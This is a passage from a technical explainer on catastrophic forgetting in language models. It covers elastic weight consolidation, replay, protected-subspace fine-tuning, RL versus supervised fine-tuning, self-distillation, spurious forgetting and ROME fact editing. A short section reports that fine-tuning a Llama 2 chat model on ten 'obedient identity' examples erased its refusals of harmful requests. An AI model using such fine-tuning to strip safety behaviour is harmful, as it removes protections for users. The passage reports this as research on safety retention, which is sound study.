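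Finally, the penalties add up across tasks. Fisher values are never negative, so each finished task can only make a weight harder to move. If nine earlier tasks each contribute a $\lambda F$ of 1 and hold a weight at the same value, the weight in the earlier example moves only a tenth of the way to where the next task needs it. A variant called online EWC lets old importances decay, which lets the weights move more but protects old tasks less. *Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning* also describes old tasks as increasingly hard to retain under EWC as more tasks are added, and attributes this to saturated weights.

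Recent work on language models mostly uses EWC as a baseline for newer methods, for instance in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026), but some researchers still use it as a method in its own right. *Navigating the Reality Gap* (2025) applies it to a speech recogniser for clinical telephone calls, and Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, trained a Google model with 2 billion weights on Lithuanian web text. They did not have Google's training data, so they estimated the Fisher values from MMLU, a public set of exam questions. The model's scores dropped significantly without the penalty, but with it the model kept its abilities on seven English tests and improved on five of the seven in Lithuanian. At the highest penalty strength they tried, $10^{12}$, the model hardly changed. MMLU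 was one of the seven tests, and the others are also question sets, so the experiment is weak evidence about abilities such as conversation or long-form writing.

### Replay and the two memories of the brain

In replay, the network practises old examples alongside new ones, so it doesn't need to estimate how important each weight is. The best-known theory behind replay comes from McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, who proposed in 1995 that the brain divides learning between two systems. As *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* summarises it, the hippocampus quickly stores each new episode in a code that keeps similar episodes apart, while the neocortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common, using a code in which they overlap. The hippocampal system resembles a lookup table, and the neocortical system resembles an ordinary neural network.

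The two systems work together through replay. According to *Theta mediated dynamics of human hippocampal-neocortical learning systems in memory formation*, the hippocampus slowly retrains the cortex in offline periods such as sleep, interleaving new memories with old ones. This keeps any single memory from dominating the changes to the cortex's connections. The division of labour is probably less clear-cut than this, since people can also learn general structure within minutes, and the hippocampus seems to take part in that.

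FAME, a system from the University of Alberta, copies this arrangement for agents that learn by trial and error. According to Leiphone's *强化学习大本营新作*, a fast learner handles the current task and a slow one merges the result into long-term knowledge. Before each task, a statistical test determines whether the fast learner should start from the long-term knowledge, the previous task's weights or, in case everything learned so far is a hindrance, random weights. In Atari games and simulated robot tasks, FAME forgot less and performed better on average than the methods its developers compared it with.

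A method can also use stored examples to limit weight updates instead of training on them. Gradient episodic memory, another baseline in the singular-vector study, computes the gradient of the loss on stored examples from each old task. If the new task's gradient has a negative inner product with any of these, the two conflict, and following the new gradient would tend to increase the loss on that old task. The method then replaces the new gradient with the nearest one that doesn't conflict with any old task. As in the two-weight model, examples learned perfectly have a gradient of zero, so the constraint doesn't protect them until the model has begun to forget them.

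Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the memory needed for replay grows with the number of tasks. The software company Red Hat added in an April 2025 post that licences and privacy law may forbid keeping old data. People who fine-tune someone else's language model usually cannot replay its pretraining data, because most developers do not publish it.

However, a language model can generate a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, froze a copy of the original model and sampled text from it. During the new training, they penalized the model when its predictions on this text moved away from the copy's. The penalty was the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They used about 200,000 examples to teach Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips.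 Given only the marker that opens a text, the frozen copy produced passages much like pretraining data, including the start of a medical trial report and some Python code. With the penalty, the trained model forgot almost nothing on three tests of science and general knowledge.

Text from the public training data of a different model, OLMo 3, worked equally well with the KL penalty. When Marek and colleagues instead trained the model to predict the OLMo text, it forgot more than it did without replay. They suspect that this gave the model a second unfamiliar body of text to learn, whereas the KL penalty only discourages changes in its predictions.

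The best share of old data varies from case to case. The survey by Hou and colleagues reports that Ibrahim and colleagues managed with a little, while Marek and colleagues mostly used one batch of old text for each batch of new. Kotha and Liang (2026) varied the share in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* and found that the best value depended on the new material. A model learning to follow instructions tolerated more general web text than one learning to code. A share $\rho$ of replay multiplies the number of training steps by $1/(1-\rho)$, so devoting half the steps to old data doubles the total.

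Replay can also improve the new skill, which partly makes up for that drawback. In Kotha and Liang's experiments with small models, the right amount of replay helped as much as having up to 1.87 times as much data for the new task. Replaying substitute data also raised the success of Llama models with 8 billion weights by up to 4.5% in web navigation and by 2% in answering questions in Basque. But Kotha and Liang say that developers rarely use replay in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers.

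Even unlimited replay cannot prevent forgetting in a model with no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained two models with 6 million weights on mostly English text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. The model first trained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without losing English, but the one trained on 17,000 tokens per weight got worse at English as it improved at Spanish. This matters in practice because developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run.

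### Adapters and protected directions

Other methods limit which weights new training can change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while thin matrices of width 8 contain 65,536 in total. Removing these added matrices, called an adapter, restores the original model exactly. While the adapter is attached, though, it also affects how the model handles old inputs, and training only a few weights can still have a large effect. In one of Marek and colleagues' tests, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.

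Red Hat sells a different approach under the name orthogonal subspace fine-tuning. The primary paper is by Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2025), in *Sculpting Subspaces*. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any weight matrix as a sum:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term measures how much of the direction $v_i$ an input contains, multiplies that amount by the strength $\sigma_i$, and adds that much of the direction $u_i$ to the output. Nayak and colleagues assume that the strongest terms hold the essential knowledge, so they protect those and use the weak ones for new tasks. They tested this on T5-Large, an older language model, which learned 5 or 15 tasks such as sorting news articles and reviews. The table gives the average accuracy on all the tasks at the end of training.

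| Method | 5 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning in sequence | 28.5% | 7.4% |
| One LoRA adapter, trained in sequence | 43.7% | 1.6% |
| EWC | 48.7% | 45.1% |
| Replay | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| O-LoRA (a new adapter per task, kept orthogonal to earlier ones) | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| Nayak and colleagues' method | 75.9% | 71.3% |
| All tasks trained together | 80.0% | 76.5% |

The new method has only a small advantage over O-LoRA, but it does not add weights with every task. On TRACE, a harder sequence of eight tasks, a Llama 2 model scored 48.4% with the new method, compared with 41.3% with O-LoRA and 23.0% with ordinary fine-tuning.

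The model lost more of its earlier abilities than the summary of "near-negligible" forgetting suggests. After the TRACE tasks, the protected model's score on grade-school mathematics had fallen from 26.1% to 7.7%, and its score on a set of hard reasoning problems from 40.2% to 34.2%, although it had improved on four other tests. A July 2026 Red Hat page for developers uses the same kind of loss in mathematics, from 29% to 2%, to illustrate the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, and compares the company's own method to writing on the blank parts of a whiteboard. Red Hat offers the method in a library for models including Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss, and suggests a setting that reserves about 70% of the model for existing abilities.

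Part of the leak may be in the mathematics. Let the columns of $U$ and $V$ be the protected output and input directions. Nayak and colleagues replace the gradient $G$ with

$$G - UU^\top G\,VV^\top$$

This removes only the part of the change that leads from protected inputs to protected outputs. A change can still lead from a protected input to a free output, or the other way round. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, point out that either one disturbs the protected terms, and their method, Subspace Tuning, removes both:

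$$(I - UU^\top)\,\Delta W\,(I - VV^\top)$$

They also apply the projection to the final weight change $\Delta W$ instead of the gradient, because Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight, which can push a permitted update partly into protected directions. In a small test, 69% of the total weight change ended up in protected directions when they projected only the gradient, and none did when they projected the final change.

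With 99% of the directions protected, Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more weights stayed within about one percentage point of their original general abilities while learning science problems. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered those abilities by 30 to 40 points. On-policy training, in which a model learns from its own outputs, tends to avoid the strongest directions without this constraint. To match ordinary fine-tuning on new tasks in four fields, Chavan and colleagues had to recompute the protected directions every ten steps, which lowered the old abilities by another 3 to 5 points. These are the developers' own results, from an October 2026 preprint.

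### When a network stops learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. The 1989 addition network forgot what it had learned, but it could still learn new things. EWC can cause a similar problem when its springs become too stiff, but Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found loss of plasticity in networks whose weights were free to move. They trained deep networks on long sequences of tasks, including image tasks from ImageNet, and the networks gradually became worse at learning until they did no better than a shallow network.

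Their remedy, continual backpropagation, combines ordinary gradient steps with resetting selected units to random weights. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that this solved the problem in tests with thousands of tasks. The method preserves the network's ability to learn but doesn't guarantee that it will remember what it learned before.

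Researchers have since proposed several causes for this loss of plasticity, and *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites work on at least two. Some units become dormant, hardly responding to any input, so their weights receive almost no gradient. The loss can also become nearly flat in most directions, so gradient descent barely changes the weights in those directions. A language model that is fine-tuned a handful of times may never reach this point, but one that updated its weights after every user's correction could go through thousands of small updates in a day.

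## Why some ways of fine-tuning a language model forget less

Elastic weight consolidation, replay and protected directions all add something to training to preserve old abilities. How much a language model forgets also depends on where its training answers come from. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers are demonstrations written by people or another model, and training raises the probability of each one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the better-rated answers more probable. In *RL's Razor* (2025; presented at ICLR 2026), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that reinforcement learning preserved much more of what a model could already do than supervised fine-tuning did.

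### Teaching the same task in two ways

Most of the experiments used Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights. Shenfeld and colleagues trained copies of it to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions, or choose the right call to a software tool. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion weights, to pick up a can in a simulator. The demonstrations for mathematics came from DeepSeek R1 and those for chemistry from GPT-4o, and the researchers kept only those that reached the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, a correct answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

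The researchers measured forgetting in the language models with six public tests of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. They measured it in the robot model by having it open and close drawers.

Training a model longer or more aggressively usually teaches it more and makes it forget more, so comparing a single run of each method would have shown little. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different learning rates and other settings, and plotted each model's accuracy on the new task against its score on the old ones. For each method, they kept the models within two points of the Pareto frontier, where no run does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. They drew curves through these models to compare how much old ability each method preserves at the same new-task accuracy.

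The old scores stayed nearly unchanged as reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning. They fell most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses. In chemistry and tool use, the losses became steep only as the model approached high accuracy on the new task. Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, started with better general abilities but showed the same trade-off when Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned them on the chemistry demonstrations.

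### How far the answers move

Many tasks have more than one correct answer, and reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can settle on different ones. Suppose a base model gives correct answer A with probability 0.09, correct answer B with probability 0.01, and wrong answers with probability 0.90. Ideally, reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and keeps the 9-to-1 ratio of A to B, so A ends at 0.9 and B at 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of B alone moves B to 1 and A to 0. Both models now always answer correctly, but training on B has changed the model's behaviour more.

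KL divergence puts a number on the difference. For two distributions $q$ and $p$ over possible answers $y$, it is

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and its value generally depends on their order. With the tuned model as $q$ and the base model as $p$, the example gives these values:

| Model | A | B | Wrong answers | Divergence from the base |
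|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Reweighted towards correct answers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | ln 10, about 2.3 |
| Trained on A alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | ln 11.1, about 2.4 |
| Trained on B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | ln 100, about 4.6 |

No model that is always right can have a divergence below 2.3. If $S$ is the set of correct answers and $p(S)$ is the base model's chance of giving one of them, any such model satisfies

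$$D(q \,\|\, p) = -\ln p(S) + D\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big)$$

The first term depends only on how often the base model was right, which here is 10% of the time. The second term is zero if the tuned model keeps the base model's proportions among the correct answers. Training on A alone raises it to only 0.1, while training on B alone raises it to 2.3. Demonstrations therefore move the tuned model far from the base model only when they are answers the base model would rarely have given.

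Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a simple form of reinforcement learning converges to the always-correct model with the smallest divergence from the base. The proof requires the available models to form a mathematically convenient family, and the researchers acknowledge that the models a neural network can represent generally do not form one. So a real training run may not keep the ratio of A to B exactly.

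The theorem uses the order in the table, $D(\text{tuned} \,\|\, \text{base})$, but in their experiments Shenfeld and colleagues mainly measured $D(\text{base} \,\|\, \text{tuned})$ on prompts from the new task. The second divergence is infinite if the tuned model gives zero probability to an answer the base model sometimes gave, as every tuned model in the table does. Real language models never give an answer exactly zero probability. If wrong answers keep a total probability of 0.01, and the model trained on B keeps 0.001 for A, the measured divergence is 3.8 for reweighting and 4.4 for training on B. Making the wrong answers less likely contributes about 4.05 in both cases, so it makes sense to compare only models that are equally accurate.

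### Does the divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network so that they could test this with thousands of runs. The network could classify pictures of clothes and handwritten digits. A label for a digit counted as correct if both were even or both were odd, so a picture of a 4 could be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They continued training on the digits alone and tested the network on the clothes. Supervised fine-tuning used arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, while reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label.

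The forgetting from both methods fell on a single curve when plotted against the KL divergence on the digits. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation. Reversing the order of the divergence lowered this only to 93%, so the mismatch between theorem and measurement matters little here. The size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how it was measured. Fisher-weighted changes, which elastic weight consolidation penalises, were among the measures at the top of that range.

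If forgetting depends on the divergence rather than the algorithm, supervised fine-tuning on suitable labels should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated, for each picture, the correct distribution of labels closest to the network's original one and drew the training labels from it. The resulting network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning and had the best trade-off of all between learning the new task and forgetting. They also trained a model by supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning, and the two models had matching trade-offs.

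In the language-model experiments the divergence explained less of the variation, 71%, but that is still a lot for a quantity that one can measure without testing any of the model's old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates. They do not know why a larger change in answers to chemistry questions should damage a model's common sense, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

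Reinforcement learning also pushes probability away from wrong answers, and Lai and colleagues had argued that this was why it forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues tested that explanation on the chemistry task. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like full reinforcement learning. Another method, which trained on both good and bad examples from fixed outside sources, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Learning from the model's own current outputs, known as on-policy training, therefore seems to matter more than learning from mistakes.

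### The components that survive

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared the two methods on science questions using the same Qwen model, but looked for changes inside it. They examined its attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. They swapped the activity of individual heads to identify a set, called a circuit, that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on the task.

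The base model's circuit had 297 of its 576 heads. After supervised fine-tuning, the new circuit had about 265 heads and contained 52% of the original ones, only slightly more than the 46% expected from a random set of that size. After reinforcement learning, it had about 296 heads and contained 68% of the original ones, compared with 51% expected by chance.

The model trained with reinforcement learning also retained more of its old abilities, yet its outputs diverged further from the base model's. This seems to contradict *RL's Razor*, but it is not a direct test, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on tests of old abilities, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also started reinforcement learning from the model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so its divergence included the effects of both stages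 of training.

The result is still a reason not to rely on output divergence alone. A model can change its wording or confidence considerably and still choose the right answers, which increases divergence without reducing accuracy. The study leaves open whether preserving the circuit causes better retention, because it covers one model, examines only attention heads and reports only an association.

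### Answers the model cannot yet produce

On-policy training can reinforce a correct answer only if the model sometimes gives it. Shenfeld and colleagues drew 64 answers to each question. In groups of that size, a model that is right once in 100 attempts gives at least one correct answer 47% of the time, but a model that is right once in 10,000 does so only 0.6% of the time. When every answer in a group is wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. A model that has never encountered a fact may keep guessing without ever being rewarded.

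A demonstration can supply the missing answer, and a technique called self-distillation lets the model learn from it on-policy. In the npm example, the correction $c$ improved the answer to a request $x$ only while $c$ was in the input. Self-distillation changes the weights so that $p(y \mid x)$ moves towards $p(y \mid x, c)$, and the improvement remains after $c$ is removed from the input.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model in two roles. The student is given only the question and writes an answer. The teacher is also given a demonstration, and computes the probability of each possible next token at every point in the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The training remains on-policy because the student writes the answers, and the teacher's probabilities tend to stay close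 to the student's because the two are nearly the same model.

On the tool-use task, the model's success rate was 42% without demonstrations and 100% with them. Each demonstration was for the same question the model was asked, so the 100% shows mainly that the model can use a solution it is given. The teacher's divergence from the base model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations.

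A Qwen model with 7 billion weights also learned through self-distillation about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. It answered 89% of the questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers, and 9% after training directly on the articles. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, it scored 98% after self-distillation and 80% after supervised fine-tuning. In another experiment, a model that learned three skills in sequence kept the earlier ones with self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning it lost much of each skill when training moved to the next.

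Self-distillation depends on how well a model can use demonstrations in its input. On chemistry questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but better by four points with 7 billion weights and by seven points with 14 billion. It needed about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and took four times as long. The student sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", although it had been shown no text, until the researchers excluded the first few tokens of each answer from the loss. Teaching a model to write out its reasoning was also difficult if the model did not already do so, and some forgetting remained.

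According to *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), the teacher in a related method called SDPO receives feedback such as error messages instead of a correct solution. This is closer to learning from mistakes in ordinary use. But Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained on whole datasets, so their results do not show that a model can learn something lasting from one correction.

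### Knowledge that the model stops using

A drop in a model's test score does not show how much knowledge it has lost. Hetherington and Seidenberg had found that small networks often relearned forgotten material quickly. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models also keep knowledge they appear to have forgotten. They pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it to answer questions about 20,000 new people.

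Within 150 steps of training on the new people, the model's accuracy on the old ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues then briefly trained the model on questions about half of the old people and tested it on the other half. Since this training contained no facts about the people in the test, the model could answer well only if it still knew them. It scored nearly 100% when they did this after those 150 steps, and still scored 96% when they did it after the model had finished learning about the new people.

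Zheng and colleagues use the term "spurious forgetting" for this kind of loss, in which the model retains the facts. Keeping the lowest layers fixed during training raised final accuracy on old questions from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried that didn't use old data reached at most 22%. But 44% is still far below the 96% accuracy the model could recover.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, October 2026 preprint) describes a mechanism that can hide facts in this way. When a model learns many new facts of the same kind, the old and new questions share part of their internal representation. If the new answers also come from a limited group, every update makes answers from that group more likely, and the shared part of the representation makes them more likely for the old questions too.

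Suppose the model gives the correct old answer, Boston, a score of 5, other old answers at most 3, and the best new answer 0. If fine-tuning raises the scores of all the new answers by 6, the best one outscores Boston and the model gets the question wrong. Boston still has the highest score among the old answers, so subtracting 6 from the new answers' scores makes it the top answer again. A change that lowered Boston's score relative to other old answers would damage the model's knowledge of that particular fact.

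In Palit and colleagues' experiments, a model's recall of some old facts collapsed, then partly returned as it kept training on the new facts alone. Normalisation explains the recovery. It fixes the overall size of the model's internal state, so a large common shift leaves less room for the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, it needs that part to answer correctly, so training reduces the shift. But smaller changes to individual facts keep building up and cause a slow loss that does not reverse.

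The same pattern appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, when it learned random facts about invented people. But when it learned which companies made real products, the old facts did not return. A car's name suggests that a carmaker produced it, so the common shift remained useful and there was no pressure during training to reduce it. In both cases, removing a single direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction had no effect. This is good evidence that the facts were still stored in the model, though it comes from only one pretrained model.

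Some of the forgetting that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal measured may also have been spurious, since they relied mostly on test scores. But they also compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means that similar paragraphs remain similar to one another, models trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and those trained with supervised fine-tuning scored 0.56. The measure subtracts the average representation, so shifting all the representations in the same way should hardly affect it. The low score suggests that supervised fine-tuning changed more than the model's access to its knowledge.

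### Words missing from the new data

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced a different kind of forgetting to the model's last layer. That layer has a row of weights for every token, called its output embedding, and the token's score is the inner product of this row with the model's internal state $h$. If $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, the gradient for its row is

$$(p_t - 1)\,h \quad\text{if } t \text{ is the correct token, and}\quad p_t\,h \quad\text{otherwise}$$

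Training increases the score of the correct token and slightly decreases all the others. When an English-language model trains on Korean text, many English tokens are almost never correct, so training keeps lowering their scores.

Each push is tiny, but the Adam optimiser makes it larger. Adam divides a weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical recent size plus a small constant, $\epsilon$, which is usually $10^{-8}$. With that setting, a steady gradient of $10^{-7}$ produces 91% of a full step, almost as much as a gradient 10,000 times larger. With $\epsilon$ at $10^{-4}$, the steady gradient of $10^{-7}$ produces only 0.1% of a full step, while a gradient of $10^{-3}$ still produces 91%.

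Han and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output embeddings alone and trained eight models on Korean. In seven of them, with 0.4 to 12 billion weights, this reduced forgetting by 39.4% to 67.9%, measured as the increase in loss on English text and code. On average, the models learned Korean at least as well as without the change. But in one of the seven, two of six repeated runs showed little benefit and learned less Korean. The range excludes the eighth and smallest model, which broke down at its best learning rate.

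The result depends on the new data having unfamiliar vocabulary. When Han and colleagues trained two Pythia models on English instructions, freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of the forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward layers removed 28% of it in one model and 40% in the other, though the models also learned less. A developer can estimate the risk before training by counting how often tokens common in the old data appear in the new data.

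Different remedies also work in the two situations, so no single part of a language model accounts for all forgetting. Freezing the lowest layers helped Zheng and colleagues, but it made both learning and forgetting worse when Han and colleagues tried it on Korean. Removing a common direction from the output embeddings after training recovered less than 5% of the loss, whereas Palit and colleagues recovered most of the old facts by removing a common direction from the layers below.

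### Smaller steps while the loss is high

Supervised fine-tuning can also forget less if it takes smaller steps at the right time. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, derive a limit on how much one training step can raise the loss on old tasks. For small steps it is roughly proportional to

$$\eta\,\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the current batch of new examples. The damage from a small step is at most proportional to the learning rate times the length of the gradient, and the gradient's length is at most proportional to the square root of the loss. At a fixed learning rate, the limit is therefore highest when the new material is least familiar, typically at the start of training.

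The FINCH method sets the learning rate in inverse proportion to the square root of a running average of the loss, up to a maximum. If that average falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles. In one test, models learned facts about 200 invented authors. The table gives the models' accuracy on questions about these authors and the average change, in percentage points, on four tests of old abilities.

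| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, old abilities | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Small learning rate throughout | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

Keeping the learning rate small throughout prevented most of the forgetting, but also much of the learning. FINCH avoided this trade-off in both models. The mathematics gives an upper limit rather than a prediction, and it assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used a version of Adam. The evidence for FINCH therefore comes mainly from the tests, which its developers ran themselves.

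These results complicate the comparison in *RL's Razor*. For their language models, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tried several learning rates for supervised fine-tuning, but none below $10^{-5}$ and none that adapted to the loss. Better schedules might narrow the gap with reinforcement learning. Prashant and colleagues used the same chemistry questions in one of their tests but did not test reinforcement learning, so the two papers don't show how much of the gap would remain.

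Palit and colleagues found that a higher learning rate made the model forget more old facts, but that part of this extra forgetting reversed as the model learned new facts. They also cite work from 2025 and 2026 in which higher learning rates caused more forgetting even when models had the same fine-tuning loss. One of these papers, by Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, connects learning rates to overtraining, which means pretraining a model on a very large amount of text for its size. Marek and colleagues' Spanish experiment showed the danger of overtraining.

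### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests and other safety behaviour. Prashant and colleagues list weaker safety alignment, more invented facts and poorer instruction following among the consequences of forgetting. A model usually learns to refuse from an earlier round of fine-tuning, and later training can disturb this behaviour as it can other abilities.

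Zheng and colleagues showed that a model can quickly lose and regain its tendency to refuse harmful requests, although their training data were not harmless. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples designed to make it adopt an obedient identity. Its score on a test of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten other harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, brought the score back to about 99%. They interpret the rapid recovery as evidence that the original safety training had survived. But the test contained only harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would have scored just as well.

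None of the six tests of old abilities in *RL's Razor* or the four in Prashant and colleagues' table measures refusals. A developer who uses reinforcement learning or FINCH to limit forgetting would still have to test separately whether the model refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary ones.

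## Changing one fact inside a language model

Most of the fine-tuning experiments described so far used hundreds or thousands of examples. Someone who finds one wrong answer may want to correct only that answer. Model editing tries to do this by changing a few weights to alter one fact or behaviour without affecting the rest. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact by editing one weight matrix. They built it mainly to find out where language models store facts, not as a practical way to train large models.

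### Finding the layer

Meng and colleagues treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its location and Seattle. To find the parts of GPT-2 XL that recall such facts, they ran the model three times on each prompt. In the first run, they ran the model normally and saved all its internal states. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's tokens, so the model could no longer properly identify what the prompt was about. In the third, they added the same noise but restored one internal state from the first run. If the right answer came back, that state carried information the answer depended on.

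Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that the model got right. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state, in layer 15 of 48 at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 percentage points, almost half the loss. Besides its attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. At the last token of the name, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve stored facts about a subject at the last token of its name.

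They then tried editing at every layer. Edits near the middle carried over best to new wordings, and layer 18 gave the best results. The traces are averages over many facts, so they don't show that any particular fact is stored in the chosen layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which questions the link between tracing and editing, gives layer 6 as ROME's default in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

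### A layer as a key-value memory

The second matrix of a feed-forward layer, $W$, turns a vector $k$ of hidden-unit activity into an output $v = Wk$. ROME treats $k$ as a key that identifies the subject and $v$ as the value stored under it. No matrix can return every value exactly when there are many more keys than dimensions, so Meng and colleagues assume $W$ is the matrix with the smallest total squared error over all the stored pairs. An edit adds one new pair, $(k_*, v_*)$.

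To obtain the key, they run the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts and average the activity. To obtain the value, they keep the weights fixed and search for a vector that makes the new answer likely when it replaces the layer's output. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "[subject's name] is a", so that giving a physicist a new field, for example, doesn't stop the model from describing the physicist as a person.

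The last step is a constrained least-squares problem. If the columns of $K$ and $V$ are the old keys and values, the new matrix $\hat W$ should minimise

$$\lVert \hat W K - V \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The solution is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}, \qquad C = KK^\top$$

The formula needs only $C$ from the old keys, which records how strongly the keys use each direction and each pair of directions. Nobody has a list of all the old keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text.

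If $C$ were the identity matrix, the ROME update would be the smallest-change update that corrected $b$ in the two-weight model. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ makes the change smaller in directions that are common among the old keys and larger in rare ones. In the two-weight model, the weights were $(1, 0)$ and the output on $b = (0.6, 0.8)$ had to fall from 0.6 to 0. Suppose the old keys are nine copies of $a = (1, 0)$ and one copy of $(0, 1)$, so that $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. The smallest change lowered the output on $a$ from 1 to 0.64. The ROME update gives the weights $(0.94, -0.71)$, which also correct $b$ but lower the output on $a$ only to 0.94. The output on the rare key changes more, from 0 to −0.71 instead of −0.48. Over all ten old keys, the total squared error is 0.53 with ROME and 1.40 with the smallest change.

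### Pierre Curie becomes a physician

Meng and colleagues mostly inserted false facts, because a model might already have partly learned a true one. In one example they changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The edited GPT-2 XL then wrote that Curie often collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. When a prompt called Curie the writer's favourite scientist, the model credited him with the first vaccine. It still wrongly described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. After an edit with KE, an older method in which a second network predicts the weight change, the model described Millikan as working in medicine too.

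They repeated such tests with 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. For the edited sentence and its paraphrases, the table shows how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it shows how often the true answer remained more probable than the new one.

| Method | Edited sentence | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
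|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND (a trained network adjusts the gradient) | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

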